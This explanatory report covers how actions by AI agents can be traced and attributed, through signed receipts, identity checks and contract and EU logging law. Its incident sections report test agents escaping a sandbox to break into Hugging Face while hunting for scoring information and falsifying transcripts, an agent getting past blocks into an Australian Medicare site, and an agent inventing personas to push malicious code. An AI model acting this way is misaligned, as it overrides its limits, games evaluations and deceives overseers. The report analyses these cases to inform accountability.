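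The company could also raise q by checking more work. If the check caught every fake, the company would have to check a random 29% of the tasks to raise q to 29%. If the check caught only half of the fakes, it would have to check 57%.

Random checks don't exclude anyone beforehand, but they can punish honest people by mistake. If the company checked 29% of tasks and wrongly failed 2% of the good ones it checked, an honest worker would lose a deposit about once every 175 tasks. Workers should therefore be able to appeal, which adds to the cost.

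The thousand glove comparisons would pass an accuracy check because they were all correct. The checker would also have to ask whether any client had wanted them. Paying only for comparisons that a client had ordered would be simpler, but the firm could then pose as a client.

### How open-source projects responded

Open-source maintainers had to deal with this problem early because anyone can send them a bug report or a proposed change. An AI model can write one in seconds, but a volunteer needs much longer to read it, and the sender loses almost nothing if it is nonsense.

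Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, announced in January 2026 that the project would stop paying for reports of security flaws at the end of that month. He wanted to remove the incentive to submit badly researched reports, whether or not AI had written them.

Ending payments lowers G in the calculation instead of raising q or P. It needs no identity checks, and anyone can still report a flaw. But G doesn't fall to zero, because researchers can still build a reputation on published flaws. People who find real flaws also lose money, and those who relied on it may look elsewhere.

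Mitchell Hashimoto, the creator of the Ghostty terminal program, released a tool called Vouch in February 2026. A project that uses it keeps a list of people whom trusted members have vouched for, and can accept contributions only from them. The project can also list people it wants to keep out, and projects can share their lists.

Vouching makes an identity harder to replace, since a cheat who loses one must persuade someone to vouch for the next. It works best if people who vouch carelessly lose some standing, because otherwise they might sell their approval. A patient cheat could still do useful work until somebody vouched for him.

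The main burden falls on newcomers, particularly students and people who don't know anyone in the project. A project could let them start with a small task or an introductory discussion, but an AI model can do those too.

For payments, *AgentValve* (2026) proposes a numerical version of vouching. Its trust network limits how much a buyer puts at risk, based on how much trust honest agents extend. Suppose three honest firms know the supplier's owner and are willing to risk $100, $150 and $250 on him. If he then creates 1,000 fake agents that vouch for one another for millions of dollars, they can still draw on only $500 of trust in total, because none of the new vouching comes from an honest firm.

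This limits the damage without identifying the fakes. The result depends on honest firms being careful about whom they trust and how much. A new, unknown supplier would start with no trust.

### One person, one identity

The most direct answer to a Sybil attack is to allow each person only one identity, usually after checking a government document or a biometric such as a face or an iris. A user may still run many agents, but they would all share the same limits and reputation. Xiong and colleagues similarly recommend limiting how much each person or firm, rather than each wallet, can influence ratings.

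Someone caught cheating could then lose access for good, which would be a severe penalty for most people. But a cheat can use other people's identities, so the real penalty is the price of the next one. The RentAHuman.ai offers give a rough idea of that price. For a $2 fake, the chance of being caught would have to exceed the following:

| What a caught cheat must replace | Cost | Necessary chance of being caught |
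|---|---|---|
| A free account | $0 | 100% |
| An account with a $5 deposit | $5 | 29% |
| An email account made by a hired worker | $15 | 12% |
| A verified account on a financial platform | $150 | 1.3% |

Mehta and Deshkumar recorded what posters offered, not what they paid, and workers filled less than 1% of the places across all the bounties. But many people were willing to sell. One of the email offers attracted 87 applications.

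Strict verification would therefore make cheating much more expensive without ending it. It would also exclude people who have no accepted documents, won't give a company their biometrics or need to stay anonymous. People who sell their identities would also be at risk. If a cheat misused an account that a worker was paid $15 to open, an investigator who followed the records would find the worker's name, while the person who hired her might appear only as an account called "User".

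## Incidents in which someone had to find out who was behind an agent

In February 2026, an AI agent's account attacked a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The maintainer could see which account the attack came from but didn't at first know who operated the agent. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. The government didn't find out for twelve weeks, but then learned the operator's name straight away because OpenAI had written to report the break-in.

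Signed receipts mainly help with the maintainer's problem, and only if the site hosting the account requires identity binding. Otherwise, an operator who wants to stay hidden can leave the receipts out. The Australian government needed someone to notice the break-in and someone to report it, which receipts alone can't provide. Most of the best-documented cases of 2026 resemble the Australian one.

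### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for people to download. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into some of the company's servers. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and had reported the intrusion to the police, but it did not know which AI model the agents had used or who was running them.

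Hugging Face's investigators had plenty of records. In a later reconstruction that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company recovered about 17,600 actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, an isolated space for running programs. These logs, which the intruder had left behind, were some of the best evidence. They were harder to read than expected because commercial AI models refused to process the attack commands. The models' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used a freely downloadable model on its own machines.

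Many of the accounts involved belonged to bystanders, as OpenAI's technical report on the incident makes clear.

| What the agents used | Whose it was |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face accounts whose credentials had leaked onto the internet | Ordinary Hugging Face users |
| A storage account at a company the report calls "Organization 1" | One of that company's users |
| An application on the cloud service Modal | One of Modal's customers |
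| The server through which the agents first reached the internet | OpenAI |

An investigator with perfect account records from the first three services would have found three sets of innocent people.

The agents belonged to OpenAI. The company had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents, which ran on two OpenAI models, got out through a server that supplied them with software packages. They then went to Hugging Face to look for material relevant to the test.

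OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection in four steps:

1. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.
2. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems led its staff to an ExploitGym run. Nothing yet connected this with Hugging Face.
3. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from the Organization 1 account, and told Hugging Face so that it could replace them.
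4. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. Its own investigation had also turned up the Organization 1 account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

The link depended on details that happened to be in both firms' files. Luitel's shared task reference is meant to provide such a link without relying on chance. Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server, which looks like a strong clue, but OpenAI's report doesn't say when Hugging Face found it or whether anyone there recognised it.

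All this took four days from Hugging Face's announcement and nine days from the first command an agent is known to have run on its servers. OpenAI named itself publicly on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to the police.

### What receipts would have added

A signed log of every outgoing request, searchable by destination, might have let OpenAI make the link on 17 July, when it was already in touch with Hugging Face about the intrusion. But someone would have had to think of searching the log, and OpenAI seems to have regarded itself as a possible victim then.

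It would also have mattered where OpenAI kept the key for signing receipts. The agents gained administrator control of the package server, which carried their outgoing requests and so would have been a natural place to sign receipts. They also obtained the key the server used to sign administrators' access tokens, so a receipt key on the same machine would probably have been no safer.

Receipts would have helped less at Hugging Face's end. The company could have refused any agent that had no signed permission from the account's owner, but the agents might then have posed as people. They also exploited flaws in the way Hugging Face's servers processed uploaded data, and an agent that breaks in that way doesn't have to show a signed permission.

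*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the test's target server. A delegation receipt would therefore have given the agents no new information, and any limit written in it would have needed software to enforce it.

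Looking for whoever authorised an action or gained from it also works poorly for this intrusion. OpenAI authorised the test but didn't intend the break-in. According to METR, the agents were mostly looking for information about how the test would be scored, so the gain would have been a pass mark. An investigator looking for a person with a motive would have found nobody and might have wasted a lot of time.

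### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before anybody needed to trace them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's report gives the details:

- **Around 26 May**, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have.
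- **On 27 June**, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **On 5 July**, after agents had overloaded the package server, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They shut the server down, blocked the known flaws and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July.

Four days after the tests resumed, agents were running commands at Hugging Face.

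On 27 June, the staff correctly identified the test that had caused the activity, but they misjudged how serious it was. The managers responsible for incidents didn't grasp the importance of the message board. A signed receipt would have given stronger proof of the activity's source, which nobody disputed. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

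The one real weakness in attribution inside OpenAI was that many agents shared one credential for the package server. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work on 5 and 6 July. Separate credentials would have made the later investigation easier, but they wouldn't have prompted anyone to start it.

### Signed messages between the agents

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents made up their own names, and any agent could post under another's name.

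On 13 July, an agent reported that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an action it hadn't intended. An agent called CDA23 then published a public key and began signing its messages. About an hour after the mix-up, a second agent announced that it had checked CDA23's signature and would hold off as instructed. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys and the board held 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the roughly 63,000 messages that METR could sort by meaning.

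Suppose an investigator has two of these messages. The first reads "I am CDA23 and this is my public key", and the second is an instruction with a valid signature from that key. If nobody copied the private key, she can be fairly sure that whoever published the public key also wrote the instruction. But she can't be sure that this is the same agent that used the name CDA23 the day before, because nothing earlier ties the key to that agent. Neither message shows that the agent was running on OpenAI's computers.

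So the signature identifies a stable pseudonym. This was useful to the other agents, who only needed to know that the instructions kept coming from the same source. The 429 valid signatures would not have helped anyone find a person or firm to hold responsible. METR had the first signer's public key and messages but still didn't locate the agent, which was missing from the first set of transcripts the researchers received. They had no time to look for it in the larger set.

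The signatures were also only as good as the agents' habits. One agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it.

The transcripts were much better evidence of identity. With an early set of 285, METR was unsure whether each name on the board belonged to one agent. A later set of about 1,300 let the researchers trace virtually any message to the agent that wrote it, and OpenAI had run all of the agents. For signatures to identify agents as reliably, OpenAI would have had to issue a certified key to each agent at launch and record which key went to which run. The agents could still have made their own keys, as these did, but an outsider would have known to distrust a key without a certificate.

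METR also had to reconstruct the times of many events in the transcripts, and some activity was missing from its data. Some agents tried to mislead anyone who might review their records, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

### Twelve weeks at Medicare

In June, OpenAI researchers had an internal model look into public spending on medicines. On 18 June (early on the 19th in Australia), one of its agents broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Australia's health insurance scheme. It got past repeated blocks and reached public and non-public files, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

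Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, didn't detect the break-in. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the break-in "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

OpenAI had kept data from its training and evaluation runs, and Services Australia had logs that its staff went through once they knew what to look for. OpenAI made the link in a review of billions of runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* dates each stage of the delay, using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

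| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it, by 12 August | Up to 55 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email's arrival to the first time anyone read it | About 36 hours |
| From reading it to confirming the flaw, on 15 September | 4 days |
| From confirming the flaw to telling the prime minister's office, on 19 September | 4 days |

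Nobody noticed anything for about the first 55 days. Once OpenAI's staff found the run in their own files, the operator was obvious, so none of the delay came from working out whose agent it was. OpenAI then failed to give notice for another 29 days. Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand the facts first, and had since learned to tell people sooner, even with partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes a second explanation from him, that staff saw the matter as technical and so wrote to technical contacts.

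They chose an inbox for public tips, which Services Australia checked once a day. A minister said the inbox also attracted hoaxes. A signature might have helped a little, since the agency could have confirmed at once that the message came from OpenAI. The agency would still have had to test the flaw before fixing it.

A more ambitious measure would have been for the agent's software to attach OpenAI's signature to every request it sent to the website. The company's name would then have been in the Medicare logs from the first morning. That would have saved time in any investigation, but there was no investigation, and a log entry naming a familiar company might have looked less alarming than an anonymous one.

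An independent record would also help with disagreements about what the agent took. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system* reports that it retrieved some. More receipts from OpenAI wouldn't settle this, because OpenAI's account is in question. The website's logs might settle it if they are detailed enough.

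Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the incident public on 23 September in New York. He complained about the late notice and said investigators would also ask why government systems had missed the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). It seems right to divide the blame this way, since earlier notice wouldn't have made the government any better at detecting break-ins that nobody reports to it.

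A week before Albanese spoke, OpenAI had published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour, along with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare case. Under the framework, incidents that affect an outside organisation go on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Publishing slowly is defensible because details of an unrepaired flaw would help other intruders, but that doesn't justify a delay in telling the organisation that has to repair it.

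### The parks service, and 50 petabytes of records

A second case followed within days. On 1 October, OpenAI told the state of New South Wales that an agent had entered a web application that held fire data for the state's National Parks and Wildlife Service. The state announced this the next day, and its investigation had found no unauthorised access to personal information (Xinhua, *Australian state reports second OpenAI website breach*, 2026).

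OpenAI had learned of the break-in that Tuesday and told the state two days later, much faster than in the Medicare case. But the break-in happened in June, so New South Wales waited at least 93 days to be told, longer than Services Australia did. Kwon attributed the quick notice to real-time monitoring of models during tests, which is puzzling. Monitoring introduced after June could catch new break-ins quickly, but somebody must have found this one in old records or heard about it some other way.

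OpenAI said it was using about 7,000 specialised processors to review roughly 50 petabytes of old records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. Anthropic, a competitor, told the same hearing that it had gone through hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian cases like OpenAI's.

Action receipts might help with noticing here, if only indirectly. Suppose a company's agents had made ten billion requests to outside systems (a guess for the sake of example), with a 500-byte receipt for each. The receipts would total 5 terabytes, one ten-thousandth of OpenAI's 50 petabytes, and searching them by destination would be quick. A list of destinations wouldn't be enough, because an agent researching public spending ought to visit government websites. But action receipts also record how each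 attempt ended, so a reviewer could start with the runs in which a website refused an agent several times and then let it in.

In the Medicare case, such a search might have found a lot of material. Cybernews cites an Australian Broadcasting Corporation report that hundreds of OpenAI's agents spent almost a week trying to access data held by another health agency. It is unclear whether the company would have run the search in June.

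### Invented people in a British test

In an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It then made up several identities to persuade the human maintainer to approve the change, according to an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine.

This would have looked to the maintainer like support from several people. AISI's monitoring instead detected unusual data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute contained the incident within an hour. It was running the agent itself, so it didn't have to find out who the operator was.

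The maintainer was in a much weaker position to trace the agent. If the agent had also used Tor to open its accounts, the internet addresses in the hosting site's logs wouldn't have led to AISI. An hour is a good time for an operator watching its own machines, but we can't tell from that how long an outsider would have needed, and an outsider might never have succeeded.

This was a small Sybil attack. If anything, ordinary signatures would have made it slightly more convincing, because the agent could have created a key for each invented person.

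Identity binding could have shown that all the supporters had the same operator, but only if the project turned away everyone without it, including real volunteers who want to stay anonymous. The project may well decide that the occasional fake supporter is the smaller problem. The same trade-off applies to the matplotlib dispute, where the agent's operator had no obvious reason to give a name.

### Who has told these stories

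Most of what is publicly known about the Hugging Face intrusion comes from OpenAI, including the account of how the two firms traced it to OpenAI's agents. METR provides a partial check. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR states that no removal was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR investigated the agents' behaviour only up to 13 July. It did not examine how OpenAI identified its agents a week later or check the claims in OpenAI's report.

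The Australian evidence is more independent, because the government's emails and the parliamentary hearing come from outside OpenAI. But only OpenAI's records could show what the agent had been asked to do.

OpenAI publicly discussed another case, which it called the "wiki incident", only after a Reuters story, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company said afterwards that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

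A few publicised cases can't show how often the operator of an agent is hard to find. Of the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI notified, only a few have appeared in public accounts. Most of the known cases also involve large developers that keep transcripts of their agents' work and eventually search them. Someone who runs an agent from a laptop to harass a stranger may keep no transcripts and has no reason to notify the victim.

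## What law attributes to a person and what records it requires

Suppose the purchasing agent had ordered 60 boxes of gloves for $720, although the buyer had set a limit of $500. Every record of the order survives, and nobody disputes which software placed it. The supplier still needs to know whom to bill, which depends on whom the law treats as having placed the order. Different laws determine whether anyone had a duty to record it. Keeping complete logs therefore doesn't by itself make a firm liable for the $720, and a firm can be liable even if no law required it to keep any.

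### The agent as a tool

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model statute from 1999. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every US state except New York have adopted it. Under section 14, the programs of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what the programs did. The Maine Legislature enacted its version of this rule as *§9414. Automated transaction*. UETA's drafters reasoned that the human intention a contract requires comes from programming the machine and putting it to use.

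Section 9 covers attribution. An electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the other side may prove this in any manner. The drafters' commentary gives three examples of a purchase order that belongs to a person:

- She types her name on it.
- Her employee types her name on it, with authority to do so.
- Her computer sends it automatically when stock runs low.

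The commentary describes a program of this kind as a tool, and as a general rule whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results. On this view, the $500 limit was an instruction from the clinic to its own equipment. If the program exceeded the limit, the clinic is responsible, much as it would be if a faulty stock program had ordered too much. An order by an intruder who had broken into the clinic's account would be different, because it would not be the clinic's act.

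The drafters were thinking of programs that follow preset rules. They also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and devise their own instructions, and they left it to the courts to adjust the definition. A court might therefore treat an AI model's strange choice differently from an automatic stock order, though the text gives no particular reason for doing so.

UETA also covers only transactions, meaning dealings between two or more people in business, commerce or government, such as an order for gloves. An agent that breaks into a government website or publishes a blog post attacking a volunteer has not made a transaction, so a victim would have to rely on other law.

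Under the Act, clicking "I agree", typing a name at the end of an email, or making a digital signature with a private key can each count as a signature if the person meant it as one. But according to the commentary, someone may use a private key only to gain access, without intending to sign anything. The buyer reviews and signs her delegation receipt, so her signature on it is probably a legal one. An action receipt that a gateway signs automatically may be good evidence of an order, but whether it also counts as someone's signature on a contract depends on what the firm set up the key to do.

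### The person who uses the system

The UN Commission on International Trade Law, or UNCITRAL (2025), has published a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the Commission adopted in July 2024. It is a template that countries may enact, with no force of its own. Article 7 deals with attribution in four steps:

1. If the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies.
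2. Otherwise, an action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".
3. An unexpected outcome is not in itself a reason to deny attribution.
4. Other law determines the consequences, such as who must pay.

"Attribution" has a narrower meaning in this law than in the rest of the debate about agents. UNCITRAL's guide to the law explains that Article 7 links an action to a person rather than to the machine. Article 7 doesn't cover authentication, which means checking that a message came from the person it names. Signed records mostly serve authentication, so they supply facts to which a court would apply Article 7.

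For the second step, the guide recommends looking objectively for the person with the strongest link to the action. Factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who gained from the action, what kind of contract is involved, and what is customary in the trade. The person need not have known about the individual steps the system took.

Benefit is an unusual factor to include in such a list, since most of the technical proposals ignore who benefits. It helps in choosing among the people who might have been using the system, but not in finding someone hidden. In the manipulated glove order, the supplier's owner gained, but the clinic and the purchasing firm were the ones using the agent in the ordinary sense. One could argue that the owner also used it, for his own purpose, but that seems a stretch, and another article of the same law gives the clinic a simpler argument.

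The factors can also point to different people. The purchasing firm deployed its agent and controlled the settings, while the clinic received the gloves. UNCITRAL drafted the law on the understanding that people often use systems run by third parties, so the clinic could count as the user of an agent it couldn't control. The guide adds that Article 7 doesn't displace the law of agency, and that the person using a system may well be acting on behalf of someone else.

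### How far agency law fits software

Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) conclude that courts shouldn't apply it directly to AI agents.

For a human agent, the central concept is actual authority, which covers what the principal (here the buyer) told the agent to do and whatever the agent could reasonably believe this implied. In one example, a boss tells an assistant to get an urgent document to another city by 9 a.m., and the assistant picks a $150 courier although others charge $100 and $75. The assistant probably had the authority to do this, because the boss stressed the urgency and set no price limit.

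A human purchasing agent with a $500 limit could not reasonably believe that she had authority to spend $720. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, the clinic might still have to pay if its own conduct had led the supplier to believe that she did. The doctrine is meant to be fair to the supplier, since nobody could safely deal with an agent if principals could always keep their agents' good bargains and disown the bad ones.

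Desai and Riedl give two main reasons why agency law doesn't carry over well to software. An agency relationship requires both sides to consent, and software can't consent. The law also disciplines human agents through the threat of lost pay, lawsuits and damages, which doesn't deter a program. They prefer to treat agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. If an absent-minded historian's agent tried to buy a $24 million book, for example, her card company would decline the payment, regardless of how a court might have ruled on the agent's authority.

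That is a reasonable way to prevent bad orders. It helps less once an order has gone through, since a card limit high enough for the clinic's normal business would probably have allowed the $720.

A harder problem is deciding whose agent the software is. Desai and Riedl cite OpenAI's February 2025 rules for its models, which tell a model to follow the platform's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. A shopping agent that obeyed a company's secret instructions over its user's would, in the legal sense, be the company's agent. In their example, a user lets an agent spend up to $450 on a record player, and it buys one for $350. An identical one was available for $300, but the company providing the agent had a deal with the more expensive shop. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

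As they observe, the purchase itself shows whether an agent has exceeded a stated budget. Disloyalty within the budget is much harder to detect, even with a delegation receipt. Evidence of the operator's instructions would be more useful, so Nelson's idea of putting a digest of those instructions in the receipt may matter more for detecting disloyalty than for detecting overspending.

### Who pays the $720

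In the simplest case, the clinic's own agent orders directly from the supplier in the clinic's name. The three approaches would likely lead to the results below, though a court could weigh the facts differently.

| Approach | The supplier knew nothing of the limit | The supplier had seen the limit |
|---|---|---|
| UETA, with the agent as a tool | The clinic pays | The order is still the clinic's act, but the ordinary law of mistake may release it |
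| UNCITRAL's model law, including optional Article 8 | The clinic pays | The supplier can't rely on the order if the clinic could not reasonably have expected it |
| Rules for human agents | The clinic pays if its own conduct made the agent appear to have authority | The clinic doesn't pay |

Article 8, which countries may leave out, applies only if the party that used the system could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. The first condition may become harder to meet over time. If everybody knows that purchasing agents sometimes overspend, the clinic can hardly claim that it could not reasonably have expected an overspend.

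The second condition gives a signed permission some legal value beyond proof. If the agent sends the clinic's delegation receipt with the order, the supplier has received the $500 limit. Even if the supplier didn't read it, it would probably count as one that should have known. So the clinic has a reason to send the receipt, and a supplier that accepts such receipts has a reason to have its software compare the price with the limit.

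Section 10 of UETA creates a related incentive to follow agreed procedures for detecting errors. Suppose the clinic and the supplier had agreed on such a procedure, and a transmission fault changed 40 boxes to 60. If the clinic followed the procedure, the supplier skipped it, and the procedure would have caught the fault, the clinic may avoid the order. The clinic couldn't avoid the order on this ground if its agent had chosen to order 60. The section also lets individuals undo their own slips, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100, when they deal with a company's machine, but it doesn't let them undo mistakes by their own software.

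With the other firms involved, the supplier's records show only the purchasing firm's account. Under the rules for human agents, someone who contracts for a principal that the other side has never heard of becomes a party to the contract, because the other side could only have been relying on that person. The supplier can therefore bill the purchasing firm. Approaches that treat an agent as a tool will often give the same result, since the supplier dealt with that firm's tool.

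The purchasing firm would then try to recover the extra cost from someone else. It could blame the software company if the assistant never passed on the limit, and a hand-over record signed by both firms would be the best evidence of whether it did. The clinic's claim against the software company depends on the contract between them. Desai and Riedl expect companies to disclaim perfect operation in their terms of service, so the clinic could recover nothing even with excellent proof of a $500 limit.

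Article 8 might also help the clinic with the manipulated $480 order, even though that order was within the limit. UNCITRAL's guide explains that the article covers third-party interference, and that "unexpected" refers to outcomes the party would have refused, or accepted only on fundamentally different terms. The clinic would argue that it could not have expected hidden text to choose its supplier, and that the owner who planted the text knew this. He might reply that the clinic got the gloves it wanted for less than its limit. Even with receipts, the clinic would need a copy of the page with the hidden text to win.

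### Evidence with and without a receipt

In US law, a valid receipt is evidence of who acted, but it doesn't settle the question. UETA allows a party to use "security procedures" as evidence, and these include both cryptographic checks and a telephone call to confirm who sent a message. A stronger procedure carries more weight with a judge or jury, but the Act creates no presumption in its favour. A court can't exclude a receipt just because it is electronic, though the party that offers it must still show what it is and where it came from.

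Receipts are most useful when somebody denies having acted. The drafters expected that a firm might need a security procedure to answer a claim that a hacker had intervened. If the clinic claimed that an intruder had placed the order, the supplier could produce a permission signed with a key the buyer keeps on her phone. The clinic could then offer evidence of theft or forgery.

Under section 15 of UETA, an electronic acknowledgment establishes that a message arrived, but not that the content received matches the content sent. A supplier's receipt that includes a digest of the order would also help prove that the two match.

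The purchasing firm could still be held responsible if it had no receipts, because the supplier may prove attribution in any manner, including by the account login, the delivery address, the payment or a history of similar orders. Under Article 10 of the model law, a party is not excused from a legal duty merely because it used an automated system. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after the airline's chatbot gave a passenger bad advice about a fare. The decision didn't depend on signed receipts, and the passenger knew whose chatbot it was.

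This rule seems right, because otherwise an operator's safest policy would be to record nothing. But it helps only a claimant who already has somebody to sue, and the victim of a stranger's agent may not.

Businesses that deal with each other regularly can settle much of this beforehand, since the model law gives priority to any procedure they have agreed. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a set of standard terms being drafted for the European Law Institute, which had not approved the May working draft. Such terms could make a valid delegation receipt the agreed test of who ordered what, at least between firms that sign them. The clinic and the supplier had no contract before the order, so they would need a platform whose rules both had accepted.

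### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the main general law on records for AI systems, but its logging duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12, as adopted in 2024, requires each of these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use.

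Article 12 lists what a log entry must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The last item comes closest to attribution, but it identifies the people who checked the system's work rather than whoever wanted the search done.

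Two other articles cover retention:

- **Article 19** binds providers, the firms that develop a system or market it as their own. They must keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control.
- **Article 26** binds deployers, the firms or people who use a system in their work. They must do the same with the logs under their control.

The provider and the deployer must both keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The Act's "deployer" may be someone other than the operator. If the clinic used a high-risk assistant rented from the software company, the clinic could be the deployer even though the software company ran everything. The clinic might then control almost no logs, and the provider's duty to keep them would matter more.

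None of this is in force yet for high-risk systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date for many of the duties, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, lists the new dates:

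| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | Transparency duties for systems that generate text, images, audio or video, if they were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI covered by the product laws in Annex I |

The December 2026 duty is to mark content as artificial. The mark may help a reader recognise that a machine wrote a post, but it needn't identify the person who asked for the post.

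Annex III includes AI used in biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The National Law Review adds credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and gives medical devices and machinery as examples for Annex I. Ordering gloves is on neither list, and doing it for a clinic doesn't make it high-risk. If the clinic used an agent to rank applicants for a nursing job, the logging duties would probably apply from December 2027. Under a grace period, systems already on the market generally need to comply only if their design later changes significantly.

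An ordinary log file in the provider's database can satisfy Articles 12, 19 and 26, even though the provider could edit it. The articles don't require signatures, hash chains, outside copies or a record of who authorised each action. These limited requirements make sense in a law about product safety, where regulators mainly want to learn why a system failed, but a fully compliant log may be weak evidence in a dispute with the firm that kept it. A provider could voluntarily add signed receipts, which might make its logs more convincing to a regulator or a court.

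Six months is also short compared with the time allowed for bringing a commercial claim. In most US states, for example, a party to a sale of goods has four years to sue. A firm that deletes its logs as soon as the law allows could have none left from the sale when it is sued.

### Standards and current practice

Technical standards could fill in what the AI Act leaves open. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, have a project on logging for AI systems, numbered ISO/IEC 24970. A common standard would make different firms' logs easier to read together, but it wouldn't give an opponent in a dispute reason to trust those logs unless it also dealt with who could alter them.

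Official work on identity is still incomplete. NIST's February draft leaves untrusted outside agents for later. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, which suggests broad support for tracing. But it is a non-binding scientific agenda, and it still lists the infrastructure for identifying agents as a research priority.

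The same report describes practices for managing agents as very uneven in maturity, with work on several agents acting together among the least settled. It spreads responsibility across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects because none of them can make an agent trustworthy alone. That is probably true, but sharing responsibility also makes it easier for each of them to avoid keeping records.

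Some firms, such as OpenAI, already keep far more records than the AI Act will require. In practice, the weak point is usually where one firm's systems connect to another's. Prakash's scan found tool servers there without authentication, and no one had adopted Figuera's receipts.

An AI agent may not disclose that it is an agent. Desai and Riedl note that agency law encourages but doesn't require an agent to disclose whom it acts for, and they recommend that developers train agents to disclose that they are acting for someone. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent had secretly entered customers' accounts and disguised its activity as human browsing, and won a preliminary injunction. Most of the signed-record proposals probably can't work without disclosure, because a shop that can't tell an agent from a human customer can't ask for a delegation receipt.

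### Keeping records and erasing them

A firm is more likely to be able to trace an old action if it keeps its records for longer, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets it keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose. People can also often demand that a firm erase their data. There are exceptions for data that the firm has a legal duty to keep or needs for legal claims.

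Suppose a buyer leaves a European clinic and asks the purchasing firm to delete everything about her. If the records were logs from a high-risk system, the AI Act would normally let the firm refuse for the first six months. After that, it would need another reason, such as a tax rule or a dispute that had already started. But the AI Act gives the firm no reason to keep the records of the glove order. The firm could argue that it needs the order and her permission in case somebody sues, which is fairly persuasive for a $720 order that exceeded its limit, but much less so for every message she ever typed to the assistant.

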